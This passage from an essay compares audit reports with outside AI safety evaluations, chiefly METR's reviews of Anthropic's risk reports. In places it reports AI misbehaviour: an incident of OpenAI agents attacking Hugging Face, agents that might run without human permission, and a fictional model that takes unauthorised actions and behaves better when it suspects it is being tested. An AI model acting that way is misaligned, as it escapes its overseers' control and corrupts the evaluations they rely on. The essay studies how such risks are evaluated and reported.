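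The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic had written about this risk in August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The dispute shows what a yes-or-no statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly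 two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Like a clean audit opinion, Anthropic's public wording did not show how close the judgment was.

### How METR's reports differ from one another

METR does not use one fixed form of conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size, coarse questions and question framing in a survey of how staff used the model. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so the risk could still have been low. The closest equivalent in auditing is a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion for lack of evidence.

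The amount of work behind each review also varies widely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the top that they used only Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR saw more material for its reviews of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone who saw only the conclusions could easily give both reviews equal weight.

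METR has also explained more than auditors do about what the public cannot see. In its review of a 2025 risk report, METR separated public from non-public evidence, and divided the non-public evidence into existing documents, written answers and interviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's reasons for five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those four passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

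### Proposals for a standard form

Several groups have tried to define what such reports should contain. In 2025 Staufer and colleagues proposed *Audit Cards*, short structured statements of the context a reader needs: who the evaluators were, what they covered, what methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports they reviewed left out important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest.

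McCaslin and colleagues took a narrower approach the same year with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is mainly for the reports that developers publish with their models, and it sets out the details about a test that outsiders need to judge the result.

In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an organisation that promotes AI auditing, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would help readers distinguish light reviews from deep ones, which can otherwise look alike, and judge how much confidence the work supports. The words "reasonable assurance" serve a somewhat similar purpose in a financial audit report.

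The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest of these to an official standard. Under it, developers of the most capable models report to the EU's AI Office on the risks and how they have handled them. The developer writes that report, so it resembles management's accounts more than the auditor's opinion. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

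AVERI draws on financial audit, noting that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's staff might have to recuse themselves if accountants' independence rules applied to them. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

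Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, doubts that "auditing" is the right approach yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work.

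The last of these benefits addresses a problem that auditors have never solved: investors cannot judge the quality of an audit from the report. Specialists who saw an evaluator's evidence could at least tell whether its reasoning was sound. But Cotra accepts that staff time and companies' secrets limit how transparent a report can be, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how tight those limits can be. A report can also be both structured and transparent, since an evaluator can name its hardest matters and publish the data on each.

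### The two kinds of report compared

| Part of the report | Expanded audit report | AI evaluators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall conclusion** | Pass/fail opinion in largely fixed wording | Free wording, from "risk was low" to "the argument does not support its conclusion" |
| **Threshold** | Materiality, published in the UK but not in the US | Usually the developer's own threshold |
| **Scope** | The year's accounts, under rules the company cannot change | A question, model, training run or company, by agreement with the developer |
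| **Hardest matters** | KAMs or CAMs | No required section |
| **Why they were hard** | Required | Up to the evaluator |
| **What was done** | Required | Up to the evaluator, though METR gives some detail |
| **What was found** | Required in some UK reports; optional in the US | Usually the main content |
| **Reliance on the developer** | No separate statement for each matter | METR tries to mark conclusions that depend on non-public evidence |
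| **Redactions** | No list of what the auditor left out | METR reports whether they affected its conclusions |

METR can learn little from auditors about publishing findings or explaining redactions, but auditors do a better job of explaining what threshold they applied, what their work covered and how they chose which matters to report.

The materiality threshold is the hardest of these for AI evaluators to copy. Readers can understand a materiality figure of £10 million and compare it with profit, but AI developers often define their risk thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. An evaluator tells readers very little by reporting that a model is below such a threshold, and might do better to explain which result would have changed its conclusion.

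Choosing which matters to highlight should be easier. An evaluator who assesses a model on twenty questions will find most of them routine and a few very hard, but readers who see only a list of twenty results can't tell which ones the evaluator worries about. Auditors have to identify the few hard matters in an audit and explain why they were hard.

### A matter in this form

The following example combines the parts of a key audit matter with METR's practice of marking what it could not check. The threshold is 2 per cent of tasks.

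> **Illustration (fictional developer and model).** *Whether our test results for Heron 3 reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.* **Conclusion.** Heron 3 probably takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 2 per cent of long tasks, which is the developer's threshold. Our confidence is moderate. **Why this was one of the hardest matters.** In some tasks, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It may behave better in those tasks than elsewhere. **What we did.** We ran 400 long tasks and separated the 120 in which the model mentioned a test from the rest. **What we found.** The model took no unauthorised actions in those 120 tasks, but did so in 3 of the other 280 (1.1 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent, so it may exceed the threshold. **What we did not verify.** The developer told us that it had not trained the model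 on similar tasks. We did not see the training data. **Redactions.** The developer removed one paragraph about its monitoring system. The redaction does not affect this conclusion.

If the evaluator had reported all 400 tasks together, the rate would have been 0.75 per cent, and the margin would have looked comfortable. The evaluator instead reports the two groups separately, which gives readers the more important figure, and includes the range, which shows how close the judgment about the threshold was. The key observation on the frozen-food division did the same for the discount rate.

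An evaluator could also cover the same work in one sentence: "We identified the model's awareness of testing as a challenging area and carried out additional procedures." That sentence would satisfy a rule modelled on AS 3101, except that it doesn't refer to the developer's own disclosures, and it would fit almost any model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between company audit reports and AI evaluations is how much readers already know. Investors in UK companies probably knew about most of the risks before auditors named them. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model, and the developer may be the only party besides the evaluator that has the facts. An AI evaluator therefore has a better chance of telling readers something new, so the disappointing results of the market studies are a poor guide to what its report could achieve.

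METR's November report seems to bear this out, since NPR reported that it had raised concern in the field and that some people were calling for new regulation. But it was not a complete surprise. Anthropic had published a more cautious statement about the speed-up in August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR added an independent estimate and showed that the figure might be higher than Anthropic had indicated. Audit reports that confirmed investors' suspicions similarly added an independent view, though usually without a number.

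New facts also create more conflict over publication. US auditors can usually avoid this conflict because the company adds any missing fact to the notes to its financial statements before the auditor's report appears. An AI developer may never want to publish the fact, since a rival could use it. The developer is then most likely to redact the evidence that would surprise readers most.

Auditors also work from agreed accounting rules. Two auditors may disagree about a discount rate, but they agree on what the goodwill figure is supposed to measure. AI evaluators have no such agreement about what counts as low risk, so the same words may mean different things in two reports. This makes a verdict alone less useful for AI than for accounts, which strengthens the case for publishing the reasoning. Readers should also expect evaluators' reports to be harder to compare than audit opinions.

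Auditors get most of their power from the law, which requires listed companies to obtain an auditor's opinion. AI companies mostly let evaluators in by choice. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't make companies need an evaluator's approval. If METR refuses to endorse a risk report, the developer can still use the model.

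METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR acknowledges that each could have left the project silently before approving the release of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part.

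METR also held back in its reporting. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each decision may be reasonable by itself, but together they resemble the informal rules that Griffith and colleagues found among US auditors.

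A company pays its auditor's fee, while METR relies on donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Relying on donations removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs access that only the developer can give, and an evaluator who loses access has much less to report. Other evaluators may have stronger financial ties to developers. For example, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

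There are also too few AI evaluations to study the way researchers have studied audits. PCAOB staff had thousands of critical audit matters to count, while METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Nobody can yet measure whether the wording is becoming boilerplate. Because so few organisations do this work, one evaluator's template could become standard across the field, much as the Big Four's templates shaped the first UK reports.

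### What evaluators might borrow from auditors

Some lessons from audit reports are supported by evidence, while others are only reasonable guesses about AI evaluation, which is a different kind of work. Even the stronger evidence comes from investors and auditors, and nobody seems to have tested whether it holds for readers of AI evaluations.

| Suggestion for AI evaluators | What it rests on |
|---|---|
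| Publish a finding for each difficult matter | **Audit evidence:** experiments and investors' requests |
| Report how close the result was to the threshold | **Mostly inference:** investors want this from auditors but rarely get it |
| Set no expected number of matters | **Audit evidence:** US counts and interviews with auditors |
| Explain why a matter has gone since the last report | **Some audit evidence:** FRC reviews and experiments with jurors |
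| Show the developer a draft and let it publish missing facts first | **Audit evidence:** changes to companies' notes |
| List the facts taken on trust and the effect of redactions | **Inference:** audit reports have no such list |
| Let an independent inspector compare the report with the evaluator's records | **Part evidence, part inference:** inspectors have found inaccurate descriptions of audit work |

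The evidence for publishing findings also shows a risk. In the Christensen experiment, reading that the auditor had resolved a matter was enough to calm inexperienced investors, and many people who read about AI evaluations will be just as inexperienced. Describing a difficult matter without its outcome might alarm them more than the evaluator intended, but adding "we resolved this to our satisfaction" might reassure them too much. Reporting a figure with a range, as in the Heron 3 example, seems safer than either, though this is a guess.

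A rule that every report should name at least one difficult matter would probably backfire, as a similar expectation seems to have done with US auditors. An evaluator could satisfy the rule by repeating a topic that applies to every model, such as the model's awareness that it is being tested. If that topic really is the hardest one every time, the evaluator can keep the discussion useful by reporting what changed since the previous model.

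Showing a draft to the company under review has worked fairly well in auditing, where companies added detail to the notes that their auditors were about to mention. METR similarly sent the four companies a courtesy draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication. A developer could use that time to argue for softer wording, but evaluators could limit this risk by publishing a list of the substantive changes they made after the developer saw the draft. Jurkovic and colleagues did something like this, telling readers that Anthropic's feedback had led to minor changes in wording and method but had not altered their conclusions.

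Inspection may be the most valuable of these ideas and the furthest from current practice. Carillion's investors could not see how poor KPMG's work was, and readers of a heavily redacted AI evaluation similarly cannot judge the evaluator's work. A second organisation with the right to see the redacted evidence could check whether the evaluator had described it fairly, and publish its conclusion without revealing confidential information. Developers would have to trust one more outsider with that information, and for now their participation would be voluntary.
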